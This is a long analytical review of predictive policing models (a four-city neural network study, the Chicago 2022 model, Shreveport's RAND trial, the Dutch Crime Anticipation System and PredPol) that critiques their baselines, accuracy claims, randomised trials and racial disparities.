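The four-city study does not compare its network with a baseline that ranks cells by their prior crime counts. In Dallas, such a baseline performed nearly as well as a forest of 500 trees. The omission matters even more here because the network receives at most 14 days of crime data, and in a cell with one crime a month, most 14-day periods contain none. A count of each cell's crimes over the previous year might rank cells as well as the network does, but nobody has tested this.

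The study also leaves out self-exciting models, in which each crime temporarily raises the risk nearby. Albors Zumel and colleagues acknowledge that these models were designed for short-term forecasts, but argue that a fair comparison would require extending their network with attention, a technique for picking out the most relevant past events. This argument is unconvincing because a baseline does not have to resemble the network to show whether a simpler method is already good enough.

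### What phone data added

To measure the value of each kind of data, Albors Zumel and colleagues retrained the network without it. The table shows how much F1 improved, in percent, when they added phone data to crime and census data, and when they added census data to crime and phone data:

| Gain in F1 (%) | Baltimore | Chicago | Los Angeles | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone data, 14 days of history | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
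| Phone data, 2 days of history | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Census data, 14 days of history | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Census data, 2 days of history | 7.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The study sometimes calls these percentage points, but they must be relative changes, because it also lists a 14 percent gain in precision for a network whose precision never reached 10 percent. The gains are small in absolute terms. A network with a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.08 has an F1 of 0.144, and a 2 percent gain would raise it to 0.146.

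Census data helped more than phone data in every column. This is surprising for a 12-hour forecast, because census figures are the same on Friday night as on Tuesday morning. They may be a proxy for the long crime record that the network lacks. If so, a map of past crime counts could replace them, and the forecast would no longer depend on the race, income and marital status of the people in a cell.

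Phone data may help partly because it indicates the time of day and the day of the week. None of the 39 maps gives either directly, but the number of people in offices and bars reflects both. This would fit the larger gains from phone data when the model uses two days of history, which is too short to show a weekly cycle. Adding the day and the hour as two extra inputs would be an easy way to test the idea.

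A police force would also have trouble getting the phone data in time. Advan updates its figures weekly, so data on visits from the previous two days would usually not be available when the force needed the next forecast.

### The University of Chicago model of 2022

An earlier black-box model attracted much more public attention. In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago forecast violent and property crime about a week ahead in cells roughly 1,000 feet across. Their program looks for pairs of cells where events in one help forecast events in the other up to 60 days later. It describes each link using a small model with only a few states. For Chicago, the program kept about 60 million links and combined them with boosted trees. Each link is simple enough to read, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. Ishanu Chattopadhyay, one of the researchers, told Cities Today that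 the data are public and the algorithm is open source.

The average AUC was close to 0.9, which is not the same as 90 percent accuracy. The researchers calculated it separately for each cell, so it measures how well the model ranks days within a cell, while the Newark AUCs mostly measure how well a model ranks places. They also counted a forecast as correct if a crime occurred within a day of the predicted date, and dropped cells with crime on fewer than 5 percent of days.

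They also reported plain accuracy, 94 percent for violent crime in Chicago and 93 percent for property crime. But only 7.7 percent of the cell-days had a violent crime and 7.0 percent a property crime, so a forecast of no crime anywhere would have been right 92 and 93 percent of the time, respectively.

The baselines were weak. The researchers fitted standard time-series formulas to each cell's last five or ten days, and these did poorly. They also compared their results with those of deep networks that other teams had tested on different data and areas. They beat the best Portland contest entries in 119 of 120 comparisons, but by then they had the records that the contestants had to forecast.

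The study also found that raising crime by 10 percent in the model increased predicted arrests by about 15 percent in the wealthiest neighbourhoods and reduced them by more than 30 percent in the rest of Chicago. The researchers concluded that police attention shifts from poorer areas to wealthier ones when crime rises.

A simulation can only show how the model behaves, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in the raw records. From late winter to summer, crime rose by similar percentages in rich and poor areas. Arrests per crime rose in the rich areas relative to the city average and fell in the others. This comparison is more convincing than the simulation, and a spreadsheet is enough to repeat it. It does not establish why arrests diverged, because the researchers had no data on where officers were, and the mix of crimes or the willingness of witnesses to cooperate might also change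 with the season.

In the University of Chicago's announcement, Chattopadhyay called the model a "digital twin" of the city that could show what would happen if crime or enforcement increased in one area. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the model's links describe which records tend to follow which, and more patrols might change those patterns.

Papachristos (2022), in *The promises and perils of crime prediction*, accepted that the model was more accurate than earlier ones but warned that misuse of its findings could do more harm than good. The Los Angeles Times reported that civil liberties advocates objected more broadly, arguing that forecasts built on biased data contribute to heavier patrols in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The researchers shared some of this concern. They left out drug crimes, doubted that any statistical correction could remove all the bias in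 the records, and warned against reading their arrest finding as a case for more enforcement in poor neighbourhoods. They proposed using such models to audit the police.

### A short regression with the same phone data

*Enhancing short-term crime prediction with human mobility flows and deep learning architectures* (Wu, Abrar and colleagues, 2022) offers a fairer comparison between simple and complex models. The researchers forecast next-day crime in the census tracts of Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago in 2020, using phone data on movements between tracts. Their baseline is a logistic regression on a tract's average crime and movement over the past 14 days, plus the day of the week. It has about a dozen inputs, close to the limit of ten that Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana set for a readable model.

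| F1 | Baltimore | Minneapolis | Austin | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime, regression | 0.403 | 0.557 | 0.579 | 0.398 |
| Property crime, best network | 0.408 | 0.571 | 0.593 | 0.406 |
| Violent crime, regression | 0.390 | 0.290 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| Violent crime, best network | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.166 | 0.270 |

In each of the eight comparisons, the best of the five networks beat the regression, but never by more than 0.014. Picking the best network after seeing the test results slightly overstates the networks' advantage. Two of the five did worse than the regression in all eight comparisons.

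Adding phone data raised the regression's F1 by 2 to 6 percent. The published gains imply that in seven of the eight comparisons, the regression with phone data did better than the strongest overall network without it. Rich data can therefore be worth having even for a department that wants an interpretable model.

Differences between the two studies could explain part of the gap in their results. Wu and colleagues forecast whole days in Baltimore tracts that average about one square kilometre, five times the size of the cells in the four-city study. In smaller cells and shorter periods, a forecast depends more on combinations of conditions, such as a crowd near bars late on a Friday after a fight the night before. A network can learn these combinations from the data, whereas an analyst has to add each one to a regression by hand. Complex models should therefore have the largest advantage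 where many such combinations matter, there are enough crimes to learn them from, and the inputs arrive before the shift begins.

The third condition is hard to meet with weekly phone data, and the second becomes harder to meet as cells and periods shrink. The network's precision fell further when Albors Zumel and colleagues forecast burglary and vehicle theft alone, which left it with fewer crimes to learn from. Even a more accurate 12-hour forecast would help only a police force that can redeploy its officers twice a day.

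## What police officers did with readable forecasts: Shreveport and the Netherlands

A forecast can prevent crime only if officers act on it. The studies in Portland, Dallas and Newark compared forecasts with police records but did not use them to direct patrols. In 2012 the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a short regression to direct some of its patrols. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of RAND (2014), describes the project as the first published randomised trial of predictive policing.

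### Seven inputs and a coloured map

The department's own analysts built the model, a logistic regression that estimated the chance of at least one property crime in a 400-foot cell over the next month. Three of its seven inputs were counts of property crimes in the cell during the past six months, the past 14 days, and the same month a year before. The other four were vandalism, juvenile arrests, 911 calls about disorderly conduct, and whether people on probation or parole lived there. Like the Portland regressions, the model combined a long crime record with crimes from the last few weeks.

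RAND answers concerns about discrimination by noting that the model used no demographic or socioeconomic data. Excluding those data is a limited safeguard, because the model did use juvenile arrests, which partly reflect where officers were and whom they stopped.

The analysts also tried RTM but chose the regression. RTM produced large, connected hot spots that local officers already knew about, while the regression produced smaller, scattered ones, including some the police had overlooked.

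Officers received a map of the forecasts rather than the model's equation. Cells with a forecast risk of 40 to 60 percent were orange, and those above 60 percent were red. When the analysts tested the model on the second half of 2011, only 25 percent of the red cells had a property crime in a given month, less than half the 60 percent threshold for that colour. Orange and red cells together contained 48 percent of the property crime, but converting that figure to a PAI requires knowing how much of the city they covered.

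The figure for red cells rose from 25 to 68 percent when the analysts also counted crimes within 400 feet. This wider count has the same weakness as the looser score in the four-city study of deep learning. If a red cell has a 25 percent chance of a crime and each of its eight neighbours has only a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one crime across the nine cells is about 68 percent.

The analysts found the gap between 60 and 25 percent by comparing forecasts with records. The same test works on a neural network, so the model's readability did not help them find its most obvious error.

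### Six districts and a difference of 16 crimes

The trial ran for 29 weeks, from 4 June to 21 December 2012, in six of the city's 13 districts. The department randomly assigned two of four high-crime districts to use the forecasts and the other two to a control group. It also randomly assigned one of two lower-crime districts to each group. RAND calls the forecast districts A, B and C and the control districts D, E and F.

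Both groups of districts paid officers overtime for special operations against property crime. The treated districts sent them to orange and red cells, while the control districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial therefore measured the effect of using a forecast instead of an ordinary crime map, much as the Dallas comparison tested a forest against a count.

Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 crimes in the average treated district and 24 in the average control district. The difference of 16 was not statistically significant, and neither was the fall in either group.

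RAND writes at one point that the programme did not reduce property crime, but the trial was too small to establish that. The random draw had only 12 possible outcomes, because there are six ways to choose two districts from four and two ways to choose one from a pair. Even if the forecasts had no effect, there was a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, that the actual draw would show the largest advantage for the treated districts. A test based only on the random draw therefore could not have reached the usual 5 percent threshold, however well those districts did. RAND used tests with stronger assumptions, but acknowledges that they had little power to detect an effect.

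The draw also left the groups less alike than RAND suggests. Over the previous three years, the treated districts had averaged 45 percent more calls about drug activity than the control districts. RAND found no significant difference on this measure, but a test with only three districts in each group would rarely detect one.

CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a catalogue of policing studies, rates the evaluation as rigorous and gives its outcome as "no evidence of an effect". That summary is fair if it isn't taken as evidence that forecasts have no effect.

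### One forecast, two responses

The plan called for monthly meetings at which commanders would agree on what officers should do in the flagged cells. The meetings never took place. The analysts delivered the maps, and each command decided for itself how to use them.

Command 1, which ran districts A and B, put two officers in each of two cars and excused them from routine calls. The officers stopped people who were acting suspiciously or breaking minor rules, such as walking in the road when there was a usable sidewalk. They checked for warrants and criminal records, and asked people about local property crime. After a burglary or theft in a flagged cell, they also questioned the neighbours, which officers seldom had time to do. A crime analyst attended roll call and helped choose the day's cells.

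Command 2, which ran district C, had one officer in each car, who kept answering calls. The officers looked for truants and drug dealing because their commander believed drugs caused the district's crime. Many came from other districts and did not know the area. The analyst usually had no active part in deciding where they went.

Both commands cut back sharply after August:

| Officer hours | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Nov | Dec |
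|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command 1 (two districts) | 906 | 886 | 883 | 364 | 367 | 394 | 263 |
| Command 2 (one district) | 243 | 430 | 261 | 46 | 51 | 52 | 88 |

Command 1 had fewer officers available because of holidays, illness and injury. In district C, officers preferred other overtime work, and the district had too few air-conditioned cars for a Louisiana summer. Some officers also thought driving to another hot spot to ask questions wasted fuel.

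RAND looked for an explanation of the overall result and found that property crime in districts A and B had fallen by a statistically significant 35 percent relative to their controls in the first four months. District C showed no significant change. In the last three months, the treated districts did worse than the controls, though not significantly.

RAND cautiously suggests that the results may have followed the level of effort, but the dates fit only roughly. September was one of the four good months, even though total hours had already dropped by nearly two-thirds, and the treated districts kept doing better than the controls through October. The control districts then greatly increased their operations in November and December to deal with thefts of holiday presents, which may account for some of the reversal. The 35 percent figure also comes from one command over part of the trial,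 and RAND chose that command and that period after the main analysis had found no evidence of an effect.

### Whether the forecast or the response failed

The police response clearly departed from the plan. All three treated districts had forecasts from the same model, so the model is unlikely to explain why two of them improved and the third did not. If crime really fell in districts A and B, the more likely causes are the patrols or something local unrelated to the trial.

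Even a better police response might not have made the forecasts useful, because they gave officers little new information. On one patrol that RAND's researchers observed, officers looked at a new map and said they already knew where the hot spots were. The coloured squares changed so little that the analysts soon ran the model only once a month. From the third month, at the officers' request, the analysts updated the map every day with recent crimes, suspicious activity, field interviews and earlier patrols. Officers said these additions helped them choose where to go.

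A forecast can improve a patrol plan only where it differs from the plan officers would have made without it. Suppose a district can cover 20 cells a month, and 15 of them are on both the forecast and the officers' own list. The five cells only on the forecast each have a 25 percent chance of a crime that month, compared with 20 percent for the five only on the officers' list. Switching to the forecast would bring patrols to one more cell with a crime every four months, on average, and the patrols would still have to prevent that crime. A trial with six districts could not detect a gain that small.

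The commander of district C also complained that a forecast for a whole month does not show when to be in a cell, so the work becomes ordinary hot spot patrol whether the spots come from an algorithm or a crime map. Some officers in the district liked the maps because the small squares gave them a definite plan. RAND thinks such maps could help most where patrol officers change often and newcomers don't know the problem streets.

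RAND recommends that future trials give both groups the same tactics and hours and vary only the source of the hot spots, which would isolate the effect of the forecast. Testing the police response requires giving both groups the same kind of map and varying the tactics. The Shreveport trial came close to this by accident, but one side of the comparison had only one district.

The reported side benefits are also uncertain. RAND estimates that the treated districts spent $13,000 to $20,000 less than the controls, assuming that both would otherwise have spent the same, but they may have spent less because they paid for fewer patrols. The model was simple enough to read but took a lot of work to run, because analysts made the forecasts and maps by hand. RAND judged that workload unsustainable beyond about six months.

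Officers in districts A and B thought relations with residents had improved, and said people now waved at patrol cars. RAND's interviews and focus groups were with police staff, and residents whom officers had stopped for walking in the road might have given a different account.

### The Dutch system, from neural network to regression

The Netherlands used forecasts on a much larger scale. The Amsterdam police developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in 2014, according to Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020) in *Wat is er nieuw aan het voorspellen van criminaliteit?*. De Graauw (2014) describes a grid of 125-metre squares and a forecast for each two-week period in a thesis written at the Amsterdam force.

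The first version of the Crime Anticipation System was a black box. Dick Willems of the Amsterdam police explains in his slides, *Predictive Policing*, that an artificial neural network linked the characteristics of each square to what happened there next. The last version was a regression, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms.

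| | Model | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Early version, Amsterdam | Neural network | Past crime in and around the square, trend, season, businesses, distance to known offenders and highway exits, demographic and economic data |
| Last version, national | Combined logistic regression | Incidents in or around the square in a 12-week period, known suspects living nearby |

The police thus ended with a much more interpretable model than they had started with. However, the register does not list the coefficients, so an outsider can understand the idea but cannot repeat the calculation for a particular street.

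DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017) reported that the police considered the Amsterdam trials a success and planned to cover the whole country by the end of that year. *Predictive policing*, an article on the risks of such systems, says CAS has been used nationwide since 2019 and calls the Netherlands the first country to forecast crime on a national scale. According to Rienks and Schuilenburg, CAS was rolled out to 168 police teams.

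They also repeat a police claim that the system could predict 40 percent of home burglaries and 60 percent of street robberies. These figures mean little without knowing how large an area the system flagged.

The published list of inputs did give outsiders something to check. In March 2026, the justice minister told parliament that the data for CAS came from crimes reported by citizens and businesses, with neighbourhood statistics added until 2022 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). The minister did not mention known suspects, which the register lists as an input. The omission matters because people become known suspects through police work, so the system did not depend on victims' reports alone. Anyone can find it by comparing two short documents. However, this benefit comes from publishing the inputs, which the police could also have done for the neural network.

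### The staff between the map and the patrol

According to the register, staff at each Dutch police team's information hub combined the CAS map with other police information to advise on where to send people, so patrol officers did not simply follow the map.

Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) spent 31 months observing this kind of work for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*. At first the intelligence officers passed the forecasts on. Later they interpreted them for police managers, and eventually they chose what the managers would see. They could not see how the algorithm worked either, so they could not explain why it had flagged a place. In the end they replaced its predictions with their own judgement.

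The accuracy of CAS is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the advice to teams was, because staff may have removed poor forecasts or discarded good ones that looked odd. To find out, the police would have had to keep both the original forecast and the final advice and compare each with later crimes.

A readable model could have helped these staff see why a square ranked high. From the two kinds of input in the final regression, an analyst could point to several recent burglaries and a known burglar living nearby. But a team probably knows both facts already, and explaining a forecast based mostly on recent crime does little more than repeat the crime record.

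A favourable example from Utrecht has the same limitation. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* argues that forecasts can reveal the problem behind a pattern. It reports that CAS repeatedly showed a raised risk of car break-ins around the city's parking garages in spring 2018, but notes that ordinary crime figures showed the same problem. Knowing that the break-ins happen around garages suggests remedies other than patrolling the whole centre, but a count of past break-ins would have suggested them too.

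### Ten years without a clear test

The Dutch police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, after an internal evaluation, and the register now lists it as out of use. The minister told parliament that the system had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. It no longer met the police's current standards for algorithms, and fixing its shortcomings would have taken more effort than it was worth.

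The member of parliament had asked whether CAS lacked clear goals and measurable criteria for success. The minister did not dispute this and replied that the results of prevention are generally hard to measure. Despite this difficulty, the roll-out offered an unusually good opportunity to measure them, because it involved 168 teams, compared with only six districts in Shreveport. The police could have drawn lots to decide which teams received CAS first and compared them with those still waiting.

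Drimble's *Heeft elk veiligheidsprobleem wel een AI-oplossing nodig?* (2026) reports that the investigative outlet Follow the Money requested the underlying documents. Debrauwer and Davidson's headline, *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* (2026), describes an algorithm that "predicted" crime for years without proof that it worked. CAS may still have prevented some crime, but after ten years of use the police should have been able to say whether it had.

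Simplifying CAS did not settle the public argument either. Amnesty International had warned that the system could reinforce existing prejudice and that it was unclear how it reached some predictions. The minister said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination and had changed the algorithm several times, partly because of such concerns. Using a regression with two kinds of input resolves much of the complaint about opacity, but the concern about prejudice remains, because the minister accepted that CAS may have led to closer policing of some neighbourhoods, and a readable formula doesn't show whether that was justified.

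### Trust and the officer's own judgement

Some researchers build readable models hoping that officers will trust them more. Parent, Tremblay and colleagues (2020) argue in *Designing an Explainable Predictive Policing Model to Forecast Police Workforce Distribution* that models nobody can explain create a conflict between police intuition and the model's forecast. They built a set of decision trees to forecast how many police resources a city would need and where, and compared the trees with a neural network.

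The trees relied mostly on the weather and recent events. Citywide weather cannot help rank cells, but it can help plan staffing, which also depends on how busy the whole city will be. Social and demographic data added little to the trees' performance, so a police force could leave those data out and avoid having to defend them. Such data may matter more in other forecasts, since adding demographic data made RTM much more accurate in Dallas.

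Parent and colleagues argue that combining human instinct with machine prediction reduces bias and increases confidence in such systems. A comparison of two models cannot show this, because it does not measure how officers react to either.

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested whether explanations affected Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Each recommendation came with or without an explanation, and either agreed or disagreed with the officer's own intuitive judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust, but officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their judgement.

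The experiment tested explanations attached to single recommendations. Officers who had worked with a short scorecard for months, and had seen where it failed, might behave differently. One experiment could also miss a small effect. Still, its main finding agrees with the experience in Shreveport, where officers valued the maps more for helping them organise patrols in places they knew than for showing them new places.

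Officers who follow a forecast only when they agree with it avoid the model's worst mistakes if their own judgement is sound, but they also miss whatever they could have learned from it. If they applied this rule strictly, they would go to the same places with or without the model, and its accuracy would make no difference. More trust would not necessarily be better, since three out of four red cells in Shreveport had no property crime in the month. Officers need a way to tell when the forecast deserves more weight than their own opinion. A list of inputs seldom provides that, but a record of past disagreements could. Officers would write down their choices before seeing the forecast, and after a few months the department could count how often the officers and the forecast had each been right in the cells where they differed.

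## PredPol in Los Angeles and Plainfield: a published formula and a closed product

PredPol was one of the first crime forecasting products on the American market and reportedly the most widely used, according to The Markup (2021). Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and George Mohler developed the method with the city's burglary detectives. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its founders published an equation that anyone can work through by hand, but the forecasts stayed private, as did most of the police records needed to evaluate them.

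### Background risk and aftershocks

The equation comes from earthquake research. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely for a while, and a burglary seems to do the same for further burglaries. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give this version:

expected crimes per day in a cell = μ + θωe^(−ωt₁) + θωe^(−ωt₂) + …

The first term, μ, is the cell's steady background rate, estimated from the past 365 days. Each later term adds the increase in the rate due to one earlier crime in the cell, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the number of days since each of those crimes. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly the increase fades.

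Suppose an invented cell has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Burglars broke in there two days ago and nine days ago:

0.01 + 0.02e^(−0.2) + 0.02e^(−0.9) = 0.01 + 0.0164 + 0.0081 = 0.0345

The cell's risk is about three and a half times its background rate, but the chance of a burglary there in the next day is still only 3 percent. If three weeks then pass without a burglary, the rate falls to 0.013.

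To find the constants, a program starts with a guess and estimates the probability that each past crime was background or an aftershock of an earlier crime. If a third burglary happened in the invented cell today, the probabilities would be 29 percent for background, 47 percent for an aftershock of the recent burglary and 24 percent for an aftershock of the older one. The program adds up these probabilities over all past crimes, calculates new constants from the totals, and repeats the process until the constants barely change.

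The result is a weighted count of one cell's crimes over a year, much like the regressions that Mohler and Porter used in Portland. It includes no data on residents. In this version, a burglary just across the cell's border adds nothing to the count, although the model assumes that risk spreads to nearby homes.

### 510 days in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles trial tested whether the equation chose better places to patrol than police analysts did. Mohler and colleagues randomised days, whereas the Shreveport trial had only six districts to randomise. For each shift, an analyst and the algorithm each placed 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, on separate maps. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random, for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers were told to "get in the box" when they had time and to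 use their own judgement there.

The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars in three police divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) between November 2011 and January 2013. In Southwest, the researchers measured accuracy using the map that officers did not receive that day, so that patrols would not affect the results. They also measured accuracy in two districts of Kent, England, where officers received neither map and the test covered more types of crime.

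| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Algorithm | Analyst | Busiest cells of the past 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the analysts were not hard to beat. The Los Angeles analysts worked mainly from maps of the past week's crimes, and the Southwest analyst did no better than a plain count of those crimes. The Kent analyst focused on places that known offenders frequented.

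The algorithm used a year of data, and its boxes hardly moved. In Southwest, 97 percent of them were in the same place the next day and 62 percent were still there a month later, while only 27 percent of the analyst's boxes stayed in place overnight. This suggests that much of the algorithm's advantage came from the background rate, meaning which blocks had a lot of crime over the year. Comparing the algorithm with a list of the cells with the most crime in the past year would have tested this, but the trial compared it only with counts over three and seven days. The trial is therefore good evidence that the formula beat the analysts' usual practice, but it does little to show that police needed the aftershock terms.

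### The 7.4 percent reduction

Mohler and colleagues report that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4 percent, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. They estimated these effects by relating each day's crimes to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. They found that 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with 0.98 fewer crimes in the division on algorithm days and 0.47 fewer on analyst days.

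These two results are not significantly different from each other, even though only one of them is statistically significant. The gap between them is 0.51 crimes, with a standard error of about 0.67 (calculated from the published standard errors), so it could easily be due to chance.

The draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes, which depended on how busy they were. A day with many burglaries brings more calls and leaves officers less free time, so patrol time would fall as crime rose even if the patrols prevented nothing. Mohler and colleagues themselves infer from the length of stops that incoming calls controlled officers' free time.

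A simpler comparison avoids this problem, because the draw did decide which days used which map. The study's tables contain the totals:

| Crimes per day in the whole division | Algorithm days | Analyst days |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 8.4 | 8.4 |

Crime was about 1 percent lower on algorithm days. The regression implies a gap of about 4 percent, and even 510 days are too few to confirm or rule out a difference that small. The trial therefore does not show whether the better forecasts prevented more crime. The study's projected saving of $17 million a year for Los Angeles is even less certain because it compares the algorithm with no patrols in the boxes.

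The article's first page discloses that Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol and that they and three other authors held its stock. The remaining two authors worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The researchers published enough numbers for readers to question their main claim. The commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a good reason to want an independent test, and for years no outsider had the forecasts needed to run one.

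### Six million forecasts on an open server

A storage server with no password accidentally exposed more than seven million PredPol forecasts. Reporters at The Markup and Gizmodo found it through a link on the Los Angeles police website. They kept the 5.9 million forecasts that the company had made for 38 American police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021.

Each forecast was a box 500 feet on a side, assigned to a police shift. The Markup counted the forecasts in every census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 residents. It then compared the 5 percent of block groups with the most forecasts in each city or county to the jurisdiction as a whole, and did the same for the 5 percent with the fewest.

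| Jurisdictions (of 38) where the group's share was above the local average | Most forecasts | Fewest forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

If forecasts were unrelated to race, each number should be around 19, or somewhat lower for a small group that lives in only a few areas. The 21 for Latino residents is therefore not striking by itself, but the pattern for white residents is much clearer. Households earning under $45,000 were over-represented in the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions.

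Across all block groups, the link was weaker. The median correlation between a block group's number of forecasts and its share of Black residents was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents, and the correlations varied widely between places. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many boxes fell on the parking lots of shopping centres in affluent white areas, and the analysis attributed those boxes to nearby residents.

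Block groups are much larger than the boxes, so The Markup also looked at individual blocks in 135 block groups whose population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 66 percent of these block groups, the block with the most forecasts had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block nearby.

The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous", saying that one department had doubled up its shifts and that the server included test forecasts nobody had received. The Markup had already removed forecasts from outside each agency's dates of use. MacDonald responded to the disparities by saying that the software had no demographic data and that areas got more boxes because their residents reported more crime.

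That could be true, but the 2021 analysis doesn't test it, because The Markup did not compare the forecasts with local crime reports. The analysis shows who lived where the software recommended patrols, but not whether those recommendations matched the risk of crime.

MacDonald's answer also leaves out two things. The first is that people report crimes at different rates. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) cites federal survey data in which people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12 percent less often than those earning $25,000 or less. Because the daily list has a fixed number of boxes, a small gap in reporting can become a large gap in patrols. Suppose two streets have the same number of burglaries, but one has a rate of 0.034 and the other has a rate of 0.030 because its residents report less. If the last box on the list has a rate of 0.032,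 officers go only to the first street, and this can happen every day.

Second, not all the records came from victims. Police and outside experts told The Markup that the data feeds included incidents reported by officers. Four agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, although the company said it advised against this because officers have so much discretion over such crimes. The equation does not prevent this, because it treats any list of dates and places the same way.

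The founders knew about the disparities. In 2018 they found that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly but was less accurate. The company did not adopt this version or send the study to its police clients. MacDonald argued that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

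### Plainfield's 23,760 forecasts

The 2021 reporters did not test accuracy because they lacked logs of where officers had gone. If officers visit a box and no crime follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the visit may have prevented a crime. Suppose a force patrols 100 boxes, ten of which would otherwise have had a crime, and prevents four of those crimes. The hit rate is 6 percent. A worse forecast that found only six such boxes would also score 6 percent if the patrols prevented nothing. Patrols can also raise the hit rate if officers find offences that nobody would have reported.

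The Markup's reporters could avoid this problem in Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, because police there had hardly used the software. Their *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that officers visited only 129 of the 23,760 boxes forecast between 25 February and 18 December 2018, and that police officials said even those visits were coincidences. The reporters removed the 129 and compared the rest with the city's crime reports, counting a forecast as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the box during the shift. They enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the company.

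| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,766 | 10,141 |
| Forecasts that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes that a forecast matched | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |

For all the types of crime the software forecast, fewer than one forecast in 200 was correct. The forecasts matched 34 of 336 crimes, or 10 percent. Geolitica did not reply to The Markup's questions.

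The success rate makes the software look less accurate than it was, because the software made about 70 forecasts for every crime. Even if each crime had matched one forecast, the rate would have been only 1.4 percent. Some of the forecasts also beat chance by more than The Markup suggests when it describes them as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or 465 boxes of the enlarged size. With 139 robberies and assaults spread over 297 days, a randomly placed box would match one in about 0.05 percent of shifts. The software's rate of 0.6 percent was about 12 times that, although it is based on only 20 crimes. Its burglary forecasts did two to four times as well as chance.

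Outperforming random guesses is a low standard, because an officer who knows the town would do so too, as would a list of the corners with the most crime last year. The Markup did not test such a list, so its analysis cannot show whether the aftershock formula improved on a simple count of past crimes.

The predictions had little practical value. Officers would have had to visit about 180 boxes for each robbery or assault correctly predicted. Recorded visits averaged about 20 minutes, so this would have taken 60 hours of patrol, and an officer present for 20 minutes of an 11-hour shift would probably still miss the crime. For burglary, the figure would be several hundred hours. These results come from one small city, and the company had warned another client, Elgin in Illinois, that the software might not work well where crime was low. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At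 Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that the company still sold Plainfield a subscription for $20,500 in the first year. The company supplied about 80 boxes a day to a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of all kinds in a day.

### The records an outside audit needs

Neither of The Markup's analyses used the equation. The reporters could have analyzed a neural network the same way if they had its forecasts. Missing records limited their work. They made more than 100 public records requests, and most agencies refused.

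| Record | What an outsider can check with it | What The Markup obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Every forecast, with its date and shift | Which places the software flagged, and whether crime followed | Millions, through a security lapse |
| Patrol logs | Whether officers went there and might have deterred or discovered crime | Usable logs from one agency of 38 |
| Crime reports, marked by who made them | Whether the forecast was right, and whether police activity shaped it | Plainfield's reports, without any mark for who made them |
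| Crime types, number of shifts and dates of use | What the police asked the software to forecast | Pieced together from forecasts, contracts and replies |
| Stops, arrests and use of force | What happened to people in the flagged places | Arrests from 11 agencies, stops from 8, force from 5 |
| The equation, its fitted constants and the software version | Why one cell ranked above another | The published equation |

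The last row matters most when a forecast looks wrong. Someone with the equation, the constants and the crime reports could recalculate the forecast for a suspicious box and see whether the formula or the data was at fault. Researchers used the published algorithm to show what it would forecast from drug arrests in Oakland. But the equation alone could not have revealed that Jacksonville, Texas, had created too many shifts, which helps explain why one neighbourhood of 1,810 residents there received 19 forecasts a day for nearly two years.

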